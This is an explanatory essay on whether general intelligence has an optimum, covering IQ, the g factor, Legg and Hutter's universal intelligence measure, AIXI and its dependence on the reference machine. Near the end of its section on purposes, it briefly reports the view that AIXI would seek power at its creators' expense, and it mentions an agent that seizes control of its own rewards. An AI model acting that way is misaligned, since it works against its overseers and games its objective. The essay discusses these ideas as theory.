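# Whether General Intelligence Has an Optimum, and Whether Enhancing It Requires a Purpose

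## What an optimum of intelligence would be

General intelligence is the ability to learn and use skills across many kinds of task, rather than just one. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) defines it as the capacity to pick up and apply competence in any domain, given enough time and information. This wording draws on earlier definitions by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter and by François Chollet.

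Some people propose to raise human intelligence with drugs, brain stimulation or the selection of embryos, and AI companies are trying to build machines that exceed it. These projects assume that intelligence can be better or worse. Some of the thinking behind them also assumes that there is a best possible way of being intelligent, which dolphins, people and computers approach to different degrees. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) calls this second assumption "single optimality" and traces it through AI research, where it is mostly unstated. The paper contrasts it with a pluralist view, on which intelligence is a family of different capacities, each suited to its own setting, with no common scale.

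### The four ingredients

An optimum is an option that no other available option beats on a stated measure, within stated limits. Looking for one requires first specifying which options are available, what counts as success, how much each situation matters, and what limits apply.

Running shows why, because a runner can be the best in the world only at a particular distance. In November 2024 Usain Bolt held the men's world records at 100 and 200 metres, Hicham El Guerrouj at 1,500 metres and the mile, Joshua Cheptegei at 5,000 and 10,000 metres, and Kelvin Kiptum in the marathon. The economist Yinger (2026), in *World-record envelopes*, fitted curves to the personal bests of five record holders. The sprinters' high speeds fall quickly as the race gets longer, while the distance runners are slower over short distances but lose little speed over longer ones. The line through the world records,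 which falls from about 23 miles an hour at 100 metres to 13 in the marathon, touches each runner's curve only near his own events. Yinger criticises earlier researchers for reading that line as the physiology of a single body.

That mistake concerns the options. An athlete who held every running record at once would be the best runner by any measure, but he counts as an option only if a human body could do it. With minds, the options might be the people now alive, every person who could be born, or every machine that physics permits, and the best may differ each time. Success in running is simply measured by time. The measure for thinking is much less obvious, and different people favor correct answers, goals reached, money earned or a good life. Limits also matter, because a cyclist would beat every runner if bicycles were allowed. For minds the usual limits are time, memory and energy,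 and Oldenburg and colleagues point out that even someone who believes in a single scale can accept different optima under different limits.

The weighting is easy to overlook, but it can decide who is better. The decathlon adds up ten events using a table that converts times, heights and distances into points. In August 1984 Daley Thompson won the Olympic title with 8,797 points as first scored, one fewer than Jürgen Hingsen had reached in Mannheim that June. The tables that came into force in 1985 put Thompson ahead, with 8,846 points to Hingsen's 8,832 for the same two performances. According to World Athletics, the sport's governing body, the 9,121 points with which C. K. Yang set the record in 1963 are worth 8,010 today. It is also hard to keep a points table neutral between kinds of athlete. *Structural Analysis of Women’s Heptathlon* finds that the conversion formula for the women's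 seven-event contest weights the disciplines unevenly. In its sample, the athletes it classed as specialists averaged 6,518 points and the generalists 6,349, although the event is supposed to reward all-round ability.

In symbols, let V(a, e) be how well option a does in situation e, and let w(e) be the weight of that situation. The score of a is

S(a) = Σ w(e) × V(a, e),

where the sum runs over all the situations, and the optimum is whichever option has the highest S among those that the limits allow. The best-known formal measure of machine intelligence, Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure, has this shape.

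An optimal mind is hard to define because someone has to choose the situations in which to judge it. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) observes that a history teacher may be brilliant on the causes of a war and lost in a physics lesson. Nobody can list and test every combination of environment and task, so any overall score depends on which ones are selected. Oldenburg and colleagues give the example of the desert ant, which finds its way home across featureless ground by keeping track of the distance and direction it has travelled. This method would fail badly in a forest full of obstacles, where an animal that steered by landmarks would do better. Those who believe in one universal intelligence can reply that ants and people use different abilities to solve the same abstract problem, finding a path under uncertainty. Pluralists answer that the common problem exists only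 in the analyst's description. The universalist reply may well be right, but it doesn't identify a best navigator, because someone still has to decide how much weight to give deserts and forests.

### Maximum, peak, open scale and partial order

Even with the four ingredients settled, there may be no best option. Whether there is one depends on the structure of the resulting order, and four ideas are easy to confuse here.

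A maximum is the highest score on a measure. Any finite group of scored options has one, possibly shared, and a test with a hundred questions has a built-in maximum, but it may mean very little. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) describes how the standard tests for AI models stop being useful once the leading models score above about 90 percent, because the differences between them vanish. A perfect score on such a test is evidence that the test is too easy to measure higher ability, and the mind that earned it may still have plenty of room to improve.

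An interior peak is a level beyond which more is worse. In men's speed skating, for example, the record average speed rises from 33.3 miles an hour over 500 metres to 34.1 over 1,000, because skaters need time to get up to speed, and then drops to 33.5 over 1,500. Something similar can happen in the brain. Shook, Galvagni and Giordano (2014), in *Cognitive enhancement kept within contexts*, note that increasing a physiological function can make a person's thinking worse. If intelligence as a whole had such a peak, it would be bad advice to tell someone already at the peak to become as intelligent as possible.

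On an open-ended scale, as with the whole numbers, every level has a higher one above it, so one level can be better than another but none can be the best. A ceiling on scores does not by itself create a best level. If each doubling of memory halved a machine's remaining errors, scores would keep rising towards perfection without reaching it, and no machine would be the best. If memory were limited, some machine within the limit could be the best.

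In a partial order, some pairs of options have no ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they do not seem equal either. If they were equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and it does not seem to be. Some pairs of minds may be unranked in the same way. If a gifted mathematician's memory improved slightly, it would still be unclear whether she had a better mind than a gifted diplomat.

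In *Reason and Justice*, his 2016 lecture to the Royal Institute of Philosophy, the economist Sen distinguishes a maximal option, which is not worse than any other available option, from an optimal one, which is at least as good as every other. When a single measure scores everything, the maximal options are also the optimal ones. In a partial order, where some options cannot be ranked against each other, an option can be maximal without being optimal, and Raz's two careers may both be examples. Sen holds that a person can reason soundly and stop at a maximal option. Applied to minds, this would mean that several are maximal and none is best. Some minds could still be ranked, since a mind that matched another at everything and surpassed it at something would be better.

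Values can conflict without producing such gaps. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes what James Griffin calls "trumping", where any amount of one value outweighs any amount of another. Someone who thought that wisdom trumps quickness could rank any two minds by wisdom, using quickness to break ties.

Pluralists about intelligence think that its different forms can't be ranked on a common scale. Oldenburg and colleagues give the examples of the navigation of migratory birds, the social skills of elephants and the distributed problem-solving of slime moulds. In their view, the idea of an optimal intelligence has no basis without a common scale, but if every strategy that lets a species survive counts as intelligence, the word no longer distinguishes anything.

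### IQ and the general factor

An IQ score is a rank, though it looks like the measure that an optimum requires. Test makers give their questions to a large sample and convert each raw result into a position among people of about the same age. They set the scale so that the mean is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15. About two-thirds of people therefore score between 85 and 115, and about 2 percent score above 130.

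Such a scale has no optimum. A score of 130 means that a person did better than about 98 percent of their peers. It doesn't identify a level at which thinking is as good as it can get, or even show that a higher score would be better. The top score depends on who is in the sample. Test makers also keep resetting the scale as the population changes, so the mean is still 100 even though raw performance in many countries has risen by the equivalent of about three points a decade since the early twentieth century.

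IQ scores stop being informative far from the mean. On a normal curve, a score of 200 would belong to about one person in 76 billion, roughly nine times the number of people alive, so no sample could establish that rank. If two machines outscored everyone in the sample, the scale couldn't show which was more able, even if the difference were large. Equal steps in IQ also don't represent equal amounts of ability, because IQ points are defined by the standard deviation of human scores. *What General Intelligence Requires* treats humanity as the only instance of general intelligence available for study. If that is right, the concept has a similar weakness, because a single instance can't show which features any general intelligence must have and which ones humans happen to have, and telling them apart takes a separate argument.

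The general factor, or g, is the statistical pattern that Charles Spearman found in such tests in 1904. People who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others, and according to Krakauer, a single factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in scores. Psychologists disagree about whether g is a real capacity that causes the correlations or only an index that summarises them.

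On either reading, g describes how abilities correlate in a given population, and the pattern can change when the population does. Krakauer treated AI models as the test-takers and found that one factor explained 92 percent of the variation on four tests among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 percent among models from September 2024 onwards. The later group had just four models, so the drop is only suggestive.

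### Purposes and enhancement

All this leaves open where the measure of success comes from. An old answer is that it comes from a thing's telos, the end or purpose it has because of the kind of thing it is. A thing is better by this teleological standard when it serves its telos better.

Purposes can also come from other sources. A clock is for telling the time because its designer made it for that. In the Aristotelian tradition, an eye is for seeing because of the nature of eyes, whatever anybody intends. A student who sets out to become a clarinettist has a purpose because she has adopted that aim herself. One creature can have purposes of all three kinds. A breeder wants a racehorse to win races, a follower of Aristotle might say that horses by nature flourish as grazing herd animals, and the horse wants hay and company. An injection that made the horse faster and more nervous could be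 an improvement by the breeder's standard and a loss by the other two. Only the purpose that comes from the nature of horses is a telos in the strict sense.

People often speak of ends without saying where those ends come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) quotes a theory of sport on which the perfection of natural talents is the end of sport, just as healing is the end of surgery. But sport and surgery are human practices, and people gave them their ends and can revise those ends. It is harder to say whether thinking has an end that nobody gave it. The philosopher Michael Hauskeller argues that a mind can be better only if thinking has such an end.

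The word "enhancement" raises the same difficulty. Therapy restores or sustains health, while enhancement is meant to improve a capacity beyond what health requires. Growth hormone is therapy for a patient who lacks it and enhancement for one whose levels are normal. The distinction is hard to maintain, because vaccines can raise resistance to disease above the normal range and doctors still count them as ordinary medicine. The larger problem is that calling a change an enhancement, in the ordinary sense of the word, already assumes that it is an improvement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on enhancement gives the example of faster reflexes, which might help a military pilot in combat but make an airline pilot more prone to error.

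Shook and colleagues draw an analogy with a muscle-building drug offered to everyone as a "general athletic enhancer". Anabolic steroids add mass and strength but do little for aerobic endurance, while erythropoietin aids endurance but does little for strength. They suspect that there is no generic enhancement of thinking either, and they want anyone who claims one to state the standard, the comparison group, and whether the goal is normal or optimal performance. Their argument relies on this analogy and does not rule out a change that would help with most mental tasks. They accept that researchers can measure real gains in performance under controlled conditions.

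Three questions need separate answers: whether there is a best mind, whether one mind can be better or worse than another, and whether either judgement needs a purpose given by nature. On a scale with no maximum, one mind can be better than another although none is best. And a woman can judge her own mind by her own aims without assuming that nature set any.

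## The agent that scores highest across all computable environments

The theory of universal artificial intelligence, which Marcus Hutter began in 2000, specifies all four ingredients of an optimum. Hutter and Shane Legg later used it to derive a score for any possible agent, and Hutter's agent, AIXI, gets the highest score. This is the strongest formal case that a best possible mind is a coherent idea, but how much it proves depends on how the score is defined.

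Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start by condensing some seventy definitions by psychologists and AI researchers into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a person, a rat or a program, and its inner workings don't affect its score. Requiring a wide range of environments excludes specialists. If the rules of chess changed, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would need its engineers' help, while Kasparov would still play well.

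### Rewards and value

In the formal version, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads up and keeps the coins, worth a dollar together, if the guess is correct. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are biased, a good player will eventually notice and change the guess.

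The agent learns its goal only from the rewards. Building the goal into the agent would limit each agent to one task, and explaining it in words would exclude dogs and most machines, which couldn't understand the explanation. Legg and Hutter therefore use rewards, as animal trainers do when they give a treat for the right behaviour.

The value V(π, μ) is the total reward that policy π can expect in environment μ. Comparing agents by total reward requires deciding how much early rewards count relative to later ones. For example, one agent might quickly learn to earn 0.9 at every step, while another explores for 80 steps at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 at every step. After 100 steps the explorer has 36 and the other agent has 90, but the explorer catches up at step 640 and leads from then on. The usual solution is to discount later rewards by a constant factor per step. With a factor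 of 0.95, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead, and whatever the factor, some tasks require planning further ahead than it encourages. To avoid an adjustable number in their definition, Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1. The timing of rewards in each environment then determines how much speed matters there.

### Weighting by simplicity

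The measure covers every computable environment of this sort, meaning every one whose probabilities a program could calculate. Coin tosses qualify because only the probabilities must be computable, not the results. According to Legg and Hutter, no law in standard physics falls outside this class.

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter weight them using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth is 58. Intelligence tests count 58 as wrong, although the first four numbers alone don't rule it out.

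Kolmogorov complexity, written K, makes the idea of simplicity exact. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something on a chosen universal computer, the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while most irregular strings of that length have no description much shorter than themselves. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so the weight is 2^(−K). An environment of complexity 10 has a weight of about one thousandth, and one of complexity 20 about one millionth. The universal intelligence of a policy is then

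Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all the environments μ. In this formula V stands for the ability to achieve goals, the sum for the wide range of environments, and 2^(−K) for Occam's razor.

Complexity is different from difficulty. An extremely complex environment could give the maximum reward whatever the agent did, so even an agent that did nothing would succeed. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity because Occam's razor ranks hypotheses about how the world works, including the parts that don't affect reward.

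An agent can also score highly and still fail in a particular environment. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note for a yes and loses it for a no. After a dozen rounds any sensible player is saying yes every time, unaware that the questioner will shoot whoever says yes in round 13. Someone who missed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still regard yes as the intelligent answer, because it was the better bet on the evidence. A policy scores well on their measure if it bets well over the whole range of environments, even if some of those bets end badly.

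### A small example

An example with three environments shows how the sum works. Environment A rewards an agent for going left, and B rewards it for going right. C gives half the maximum reward to an agent that picks one side and keeps to it, and nothing to an agent that tries both. Their complexities are 1, 2 and 3, so their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125.

| Policy | Reward in A | Reward in B | Reward in C | Score |
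|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5625 |
| Always right | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3125 |
| Try both and learn | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |

The learner's score is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.125 × 0 = 0.6, the highest of the three. It comes first in none of the environments and last in C, but it wins overall because it does fairly well in the two environments with the most weight. Someone who knew the environment in advance could choose the best policy for each and reach 0.8125, so having to find out which environment it is in lowers an agent's score.

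### AIXI

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) combines two older theories. One is Ray Solomonoff's 1960s theory of prediction. Solomonoff's predictor starts with every computable hypothesis about the source of its data, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, drops those that the data contradict and averages the predictions of the rest. If the true source is computable, these predictions approach the true probabilities. The expected squared errors, summed over an endless sequence, stay below a limit roughly proportional to the complexity of the source, so the predictor makes few mistakes while learning a simple world.

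The other is decision theory, in which an agent that knows the probabilities picks the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI uses Solomonoff's mixture in place of the probabilities it doesn't know. Before each action, it considers every program that would have produced its history so far, giving shorter programs more weight. It then works out the total reward each program would return for each possible action, assuming it will also make the best choice at every later step. It takes the action with the highest weighted average, observes the result and repeats the calculation. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) extends the scheme to quantum information.

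AIXI has the top score almost by construction. An agent's score is the weighted sum of its values across environments, which is the same as its expected reward when the environment is picked at random with probability proportional to its weight. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, write this as Υ(π) = V(π, ξ), where ξ is Solomonoff's mixture. AIXI is by definition the policy that maximises V(π, ξ), so it also maximises Υ if the agent and the measure use the same reference machine. In the small example, an AIXI-like planner would regard A as twice as likely as B and four times as likely as C. It would calculate expected rewards for the policies in the same proportions as the table's last column, and so choose to learn.

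Hutter first designed AIXI and then constructed an ordering of agents to reflect its equations, and Legg and Hutter derived their measure from that ordering. A proof that AIXI has the highest score therefore gives no independent evidence that the score measures intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, still defines AIXI as the end of the continuum of machine intelligence.

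A highest-scoring agent does not always exist. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove that an optimal policy exists when the agent's utility is continuous, which means roughly that events in the very distant future make almost no difference to it. Without continuity there may be no optimal policy, and they give a counterexample based on a reward of 1 − 1/t. Suppose an agent may stop a game once and receives that reward if it stops at step t. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but waiting forever yields nothing. Total reward in this game never exceeds 1, so the rule that total reward may not exceed 1 does not by itself guarantee a maximum. A finite lifetime does guarantee one, because an agent with finitely many possible actions and observations then has only finitely many ways to behave.

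Hutter proves less about AIXI's actual performance than its top score suggests. He expects, but has not proved, that it is universally optimal, meaning that no other program could learn to solve problems significantly faster. He does prove that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This is a weak distinction, since all three policies in the small example are Pareto optimal when compared with one another. AIXI also performs as well as possible in the long run wherever a general agent can do so, but Hutter shows that no agent can do so in every environment. An agent's experiment, unlike a predictor's wrong guess, may lose it something it can't regain, as in environment C.

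### Claims and omissions

Unlike an IQ score, Υ does not depend on how other agents perform. Legg and Hutter also write that the measure is "in no way anthropocentric" and depends on no subjective criteria.

The claim that the measure is not anthropocentric is largely fair. Nothing in the formula refers to human senses, language or culture. Legg and Hutter suggest that people may not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the brain specialises in processing information from the human sense organs. If they are right, a person who scored badly could reasonably ask why this score should be the one that matters.

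The claim that the measure is free of subjective criteria is harder to accept. Legg and Hutter concede that a different reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher. Their use of Occam's razor to justify the weights is also rejected in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which otherwise welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments. Someone can accept the razor as a guide to what to believe without accepting it as a guide to what is important. A hospital that wants a diagnostic program already knows roughly which environment the program will face, and has no reason to care more about simpler ones. Legg and Hutter could answer that a very general learner would master the hospital's problems too. That is plausible near the top of the scale, but it doesn't help the hospital choose between two ordinary programs.

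Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. AIXI is also uncomputable. Legg and Hutter compare their definition with the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one without any significant regularity. Nobody can check for every possible regularity, but if mathematicians defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. This is a good defence of an uncomputable definition, but nobody can build AIXI, so it can't be the best agent if the options are limited to machines that someone could build.

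The measure also ignores how much computation an agent uses. An agent that looks up its answers in an impossibly large table scores as high as one that reaches the same answers by an efficient method. Legg and Hutter think this is right. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argue, we would not call it more intelligent than the human because its brain was smaller. They value efficiency but treat it as a separate quality. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) brings in energy by replacing the infinite sum with a finite list of weighted tasks. This score can be calculated, but someone has to choose the tasks and weights, as with the decathlon tables.

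The theory of AIXI also treats the agent as separate from the world it learns about. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to agents that are part of their world and share it with other learners. It treats AIXI as the theoretical gold standard for a single learner, but notes that AIXI's optimality depends on the weights it starts with.

### A practical test

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) turned the definition into a working test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They generated environments by choosing the bits of a program at random. A particular program of length l has probability 2^(−l) of being chosen, so short programs appear more often, and a plain average over the sample replaces the weighted sum.

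This method avoids calculating complexity. The older C-test, by José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado, has people or machines continue series of letters such as a, d, g, j, and grades each series by a computable measure related to K. According to Legg and Veness, finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program for that test meant running more than two trillion programs. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) continues this work with a C-test that uses large language models as its reference.

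Legg and Veness based their reference machine on BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and added an instruction that produces random symbols. They let rewards range from −100 to +100 and allowed each environment 1,000 computing steps per turn. They discarded the programs that exceeded this limit, about 10 percent of the total.

Legg and Veness then compared six agents, using 10,000 samples in each test for all but the slowest. When the agents had 100,000 turns in each environment, they ranked as expected. A random agent came last, followed by one that remembered only the average reward of each action, then three versions of a standard learning method called Q-learning. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation to AIXI, came first. With fewer turns it no longer came first, apparently because its more complex model of the world takes longer to learn, and attempts to modify it for shorter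 runs failed. More planning effort consistently raised its score, while a longer memory seemed to stop helping beyond some point.

The expected order is encouraging but limited evidence, because Legg and Veness judged the test by whether it agreed with their existing beliefs about the agents. The change in MC-AIXI's rank is more informative, because it means the best agent in the test depended on how long the agents had to learn, which the experimenters decided. Legg and Veness worried most about the reference machine. Minor changes to theirs left the results much the same, but they didn't try a different machine.

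Legg and Veness tested no people. They discuss a related experiment by Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, in which people did no better than a simple Q-learning program. They suspect that the random patterns in that experiment's environments suited algorithms better than humans. They may well be right, but random programs would probably put people at a similar disadvantage. When Legg and Veness looked through their own environments, they could not understand many of those whose programs were about 30 symbols long.

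### Whether the measure contains a purpose

The measure allows for many goals, since its environments include games that reward winning, games that reward losing and anything else a program can specify. But in every environment, the agent's task is to collect reward. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the goal is in a sense fixed, just as an animal in training may always be after more treats. In a broader sense it is flexible, because the trainer can give treats for any trick.

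These purposes come from whoever sets up the rewards. Hutter expects people to do this for AI systems, because they will want to decide what counts as good behaviour. The agent's purpose is like a clock's and involves no telos, because nothing in the agent's nature determines what it should pursue. Legg and Hutter deliberately keep the rewards outside the agent's control. They note that the human reward system is internal, as with the pain of touching something hot, but that an agent with complete control over its own rewards could give itself the maximum, much as a person might take drugs.

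AIQ goes further in treating opposite goals alike. The first bit of each program determines whether to reverse the rewards, and Legg and Veness ran every program both ways, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average. So does any agent that ignores rewards. If one environment rewarded a robot for each nest it built, the reversed version would penalise it by the same amount, and the two would cancel out for a robot that built nests whenever it could. A follower of Aristotle might say that a bird that builds well is good of its kind because nest-building belongs to its nature. In this test, the most skilful builder and the clumsiest would both score zero unless they changed their behaviour in response to reward.

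The measure thus doesn't depend on a natural purpose, but it does depend on the assumption that a better mind is one that gets more of whatever the environment rewards. Legg and Hutter make this assumption part of their definition. They accept that an agent might be intelligent in an abstract sense without any objective, but set that possibility aside because nobody could observe such intelligence and it would have no practical consequence.

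Wyeth and Hutter relax the assumption about reward by letting an agent maximise a utility function instead of an external reward signal. The function assigns a value to each possible history of the agent's actions and observations. They do this partly for safety, since they think AIXI would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards the creators chose. On their account, each continuous utility function has an optimal policy, but a policy that is optimal for one may be terrible for another. The mathematics does not determine which utility function a mind ought to have.

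## How the highest scorer changes with the weighting of problems

Legg and Hutter weight each environment by the length of its shortest program, which depends on the reference machine, the computer that runs the program. In the small example with environments A, B and C, the policy of trying both sides and learning scored highest when the complexities were 1, 2 and 3 bits. Another reference machine might have a short built-in instruction for C, which gives half the maximum reward to an agent that picks one side and keeps to it. If C then has a complexity of 1 bit, A of 2 and B of 3, the weights become 0.5 for C, 0.25 for A and 0.125 for B.

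| Policy | Score when A is simplest | Score when C is simplest |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.5625 | 0.5 |
| Always right | 0.3125 | 0.375 |
| Try both and learn | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The learner's new score is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.125 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3. It drops from first place to last, although every policy earns the same reward in each environment as before. A planner using the new machine and limited to these three policies would always go left.

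### The invariance theorem

Legg and Hutter know that the machine can affect the ranking. But as the computer scientist Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, describes their view, they think it acceptable to pick any universal machine because of the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines U and U′, this theorem provides a constant c such that

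|K_U(x) − K_U′(x)| ≤ c for every x.

The theorem holds because a universal computer can simulate any other. Any program for U′ will run on U with an interpreter in front of it. The interpreter may be long, but the same one works for every program, so it always adds the same number of bits.

The difference is negligible for long strings, since a 1,000-bit interpreter adds only 0.1% to the length of a million-bit program. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the theorem also limits how much the choice of machine affects prediction. The bound on the errors of Solomonoff's predictor depends on complexity, so changing the machine changes that bound only by a fixed amount, however long the sequence goes on.

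The theorem limits changes in the intelligence score much less tightly, because the weights are powers of two. A difference of c bits in complexity can change a weight by a factor of 2^c, which is 1,024 for 10 bits and more than 10^30 for 100 bits. If an agent scores 0.9 on one machine, the theorem guarantees it only 0.9/1,024, or less than 0.001, on another machine where complexities differ by up to 10 bits. Even a few bits matter a great deal for the simplest environments, which carry most of the weight. In the small example, the learner went from first to last although no complexity changed by more than two bits.

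Unlike a predictor, an agent may also never find out what it missed. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI has no equivalent of the invariance theorem. Their paper carries some weight because Hutter invented AIXI.

### Priors that make AIXI fail

A prior is the set of weights an agent initially gives to possible environments. Leike and Hutter construct what they call a dogmatic prior from any policy that a program could follow, such as always going left. This prior gives nearly all the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but sends the agent to "hell", where reward is zero forever, the first time it deviates. The remaining weight, a small fraction of about ε, goes to the ordinary mixture of all computable environments.

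If ε is 0.01, the agent starts out 99 percent sure that going right leads to hell. The expected value of going right is then at most 0.0099, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the agent will go left as long as it expects more than 0.01 from that. Experience can't correct the belief, because the dangerous environment produces the same observations as the ordinary mixture until the agent deviates. AIXI learns to predict the results of actions it takes, but not of actions it never takes.

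A dogma can greatly reduce AIXI's reward. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns a reward for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. A policy that gets only every third bit right earns a third of the maximum, so an AIXI with that policy as its dogma does worse than random guessing, which earns half. On a row of slot machines, a dogmatic AIXI could keep playing any machine that pays something, however much better the others were. In the prediction task, an agent that cares only about its next reward avoids this problem, because no threat of later punishment deters it.

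A machine similar to the ordinary one is enough to produce this prior. Leike and Hutter calculate that running the ordinary machine's programs on the dogmatic machine takes only about seven extra bits when ε is 0.01. Running the dogmatic machine's programs on the ordinary one requires an interpreter that includes a description of the policy, which is short for a simple policy like always going left.

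Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior, under which AIXI has no reason to prefer any action. Suppose an agent lives for 100 steps and can go left or right at each. Every program on their machine begins with 100 bits, one for each step, and each bit either leaves the agent's action alone or swaps it for the other. For every environment that rewards going left, there is an equally weighted copy that rewards going right. The agent's expected reward is the same whatever it does, so every policy is optimal. They accept that this machine is unnatural, since it has no programs of 100 bits or fewer and its designer has to know in advance how long the agent will live.

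### What happens to the score

AIXI still has the highest score if the agent and the measure use the same universal Turing machine. Leike and Hutter show that if they use different machines, an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value on the ordinary measure, because the policy its prior makes it follow may be terrible.

Changing the measure can also lower AIXI's score without changing AIXI itself. The new measure can put 99 percent of the weight on an environment that always gives zero reward after AIXI's first action and full reward after any other first action. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. For any computable policy, including one that does nothing, a suitable choice of machine brings its score as close as desired to the highest score.

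Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective". That seems too strong if it suggests that all choices of machine are equally reasonable. They prove that bad machines exist, but nobody would choose a dogmatic machine for an intelligence test by accident. Still, one free choice can reverse the ranking, which is enough to refute Legg and Hutter's claim to have avoided subjective criteria.

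Hibbard had already found a simpler way to bias the measure. For any environment, such as chess against a particular opponent, one can build a machine on which the one-bit program "1" produces it. The program for every other environment is eleven zeros followed by the program that the ordinary machine would have required. Chess then has a weight of one half and all the other environments together weigh less than a thousandth, so an agent's score depends almost entirely on its success at chess. Deep Blue, the kind of specialist that Legg and Hutter wanted to exclude, could outscore almost everyone on this machine. *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence* takes the idea further, with a machine on which the contributions of all environments but one cancel out exactly for certain agents.

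Ordinary machines concentrate the weight too, though less severely. The weights can't add up to more than 1, so a finite number of environments always determines nearly all of the score. Hibbard points out that lucky early choices in simple environments may count for more than good choices in difficult ones. He also questions whether Occam's razor applies here. The razor favours short programs as answers, but the programs in the measure are more like exam questions, and harder questions arguably should carry more marks. He accepts that marks can't keep rising with difficulty, because if infinitely many questions share a finite total, the marks for each question must eventually get smaller and smaller.

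### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Pareto optimality doesn't depend on how the environments are weighted, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy, however bad, is Pareto optimal over all computable environments.

Suppose a rival did at least as well as a lazy policy in every environment and better in one. The two policies must then act differently after some shared history. For example, the lazy policy might do nothing while the rival goes left. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives full reward forever to an agent that does nothing and zero forever to any other. The lazy policy beats the rival there, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even if neither policy is, because it has to store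 only one finite history and one action.

This result means that, over all computable environments, no mind ever matches another in every environment and surpasses it in at least one. That rules out the easiest way to call one mind better than another without choosing weights. The comparison can work only if someone first narrows the range of environments, for example by excluding those that reward an agent for doing nothing. Leike and Hutter note that the environment in their proof is quite simple, so a modest narrowing may not be enough.

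### The no-free-lunch theorem

Giving every problem the same weight makes all methods equally good, though it seems like a way to avoid favouring any problem. For example, suppose that two places, a and b, each have a value of 1 if they hold a prize and 0 if they don't, which gives four possible arrangements. One searcher looks at a and then b, and the other looks at b and then a.

| Value at a | Value at b | Prize on first look, starting at a | Prize on first look, starting at b |
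|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | No |
| 0 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

Each searcher finds a prize on the first look in two of the four arrangements. After the second look, both have seen everything. Their average success is therefore the same after each look, which proves the theorem for this case.

When there are more places, a searcher still can't improve its average result by using what it has already seen to decide where to look next. If there is a third place, c, there are eight arrangements. A searcher that finds a prize at a has four arrangements left, of which two have a prize at b and two have a prize at c. The numbers are the same if it finds nothing at a. Whatever a searcher has seen, exactly half of the remaining arrangements have a prize at any given place it hasn't visited, so no rule for choosing the next place can do better on average than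 another. David Wolpert and William Macready published the general theorem in 1997. It applies to the average performance, over all finite problems, of any optimisation method that never tries the same point twice.

Hibbard proved a no-free-lunch theorem for agents. He considered environments with a finite number of states that never return to the same state, and weighted all environments of the same size equally. For each environment, there are then others that differ from it only in the reward for one action in one state. An agent behaves identically in all of these until it reaches that state, and it can't return to use what it learned there. The different rewards therefore average out, and every agent gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. Hibbard admits that the ban on repeated states looks artificial, but thinks the physical universe satisfies it because of the second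 law of thermodynamics.

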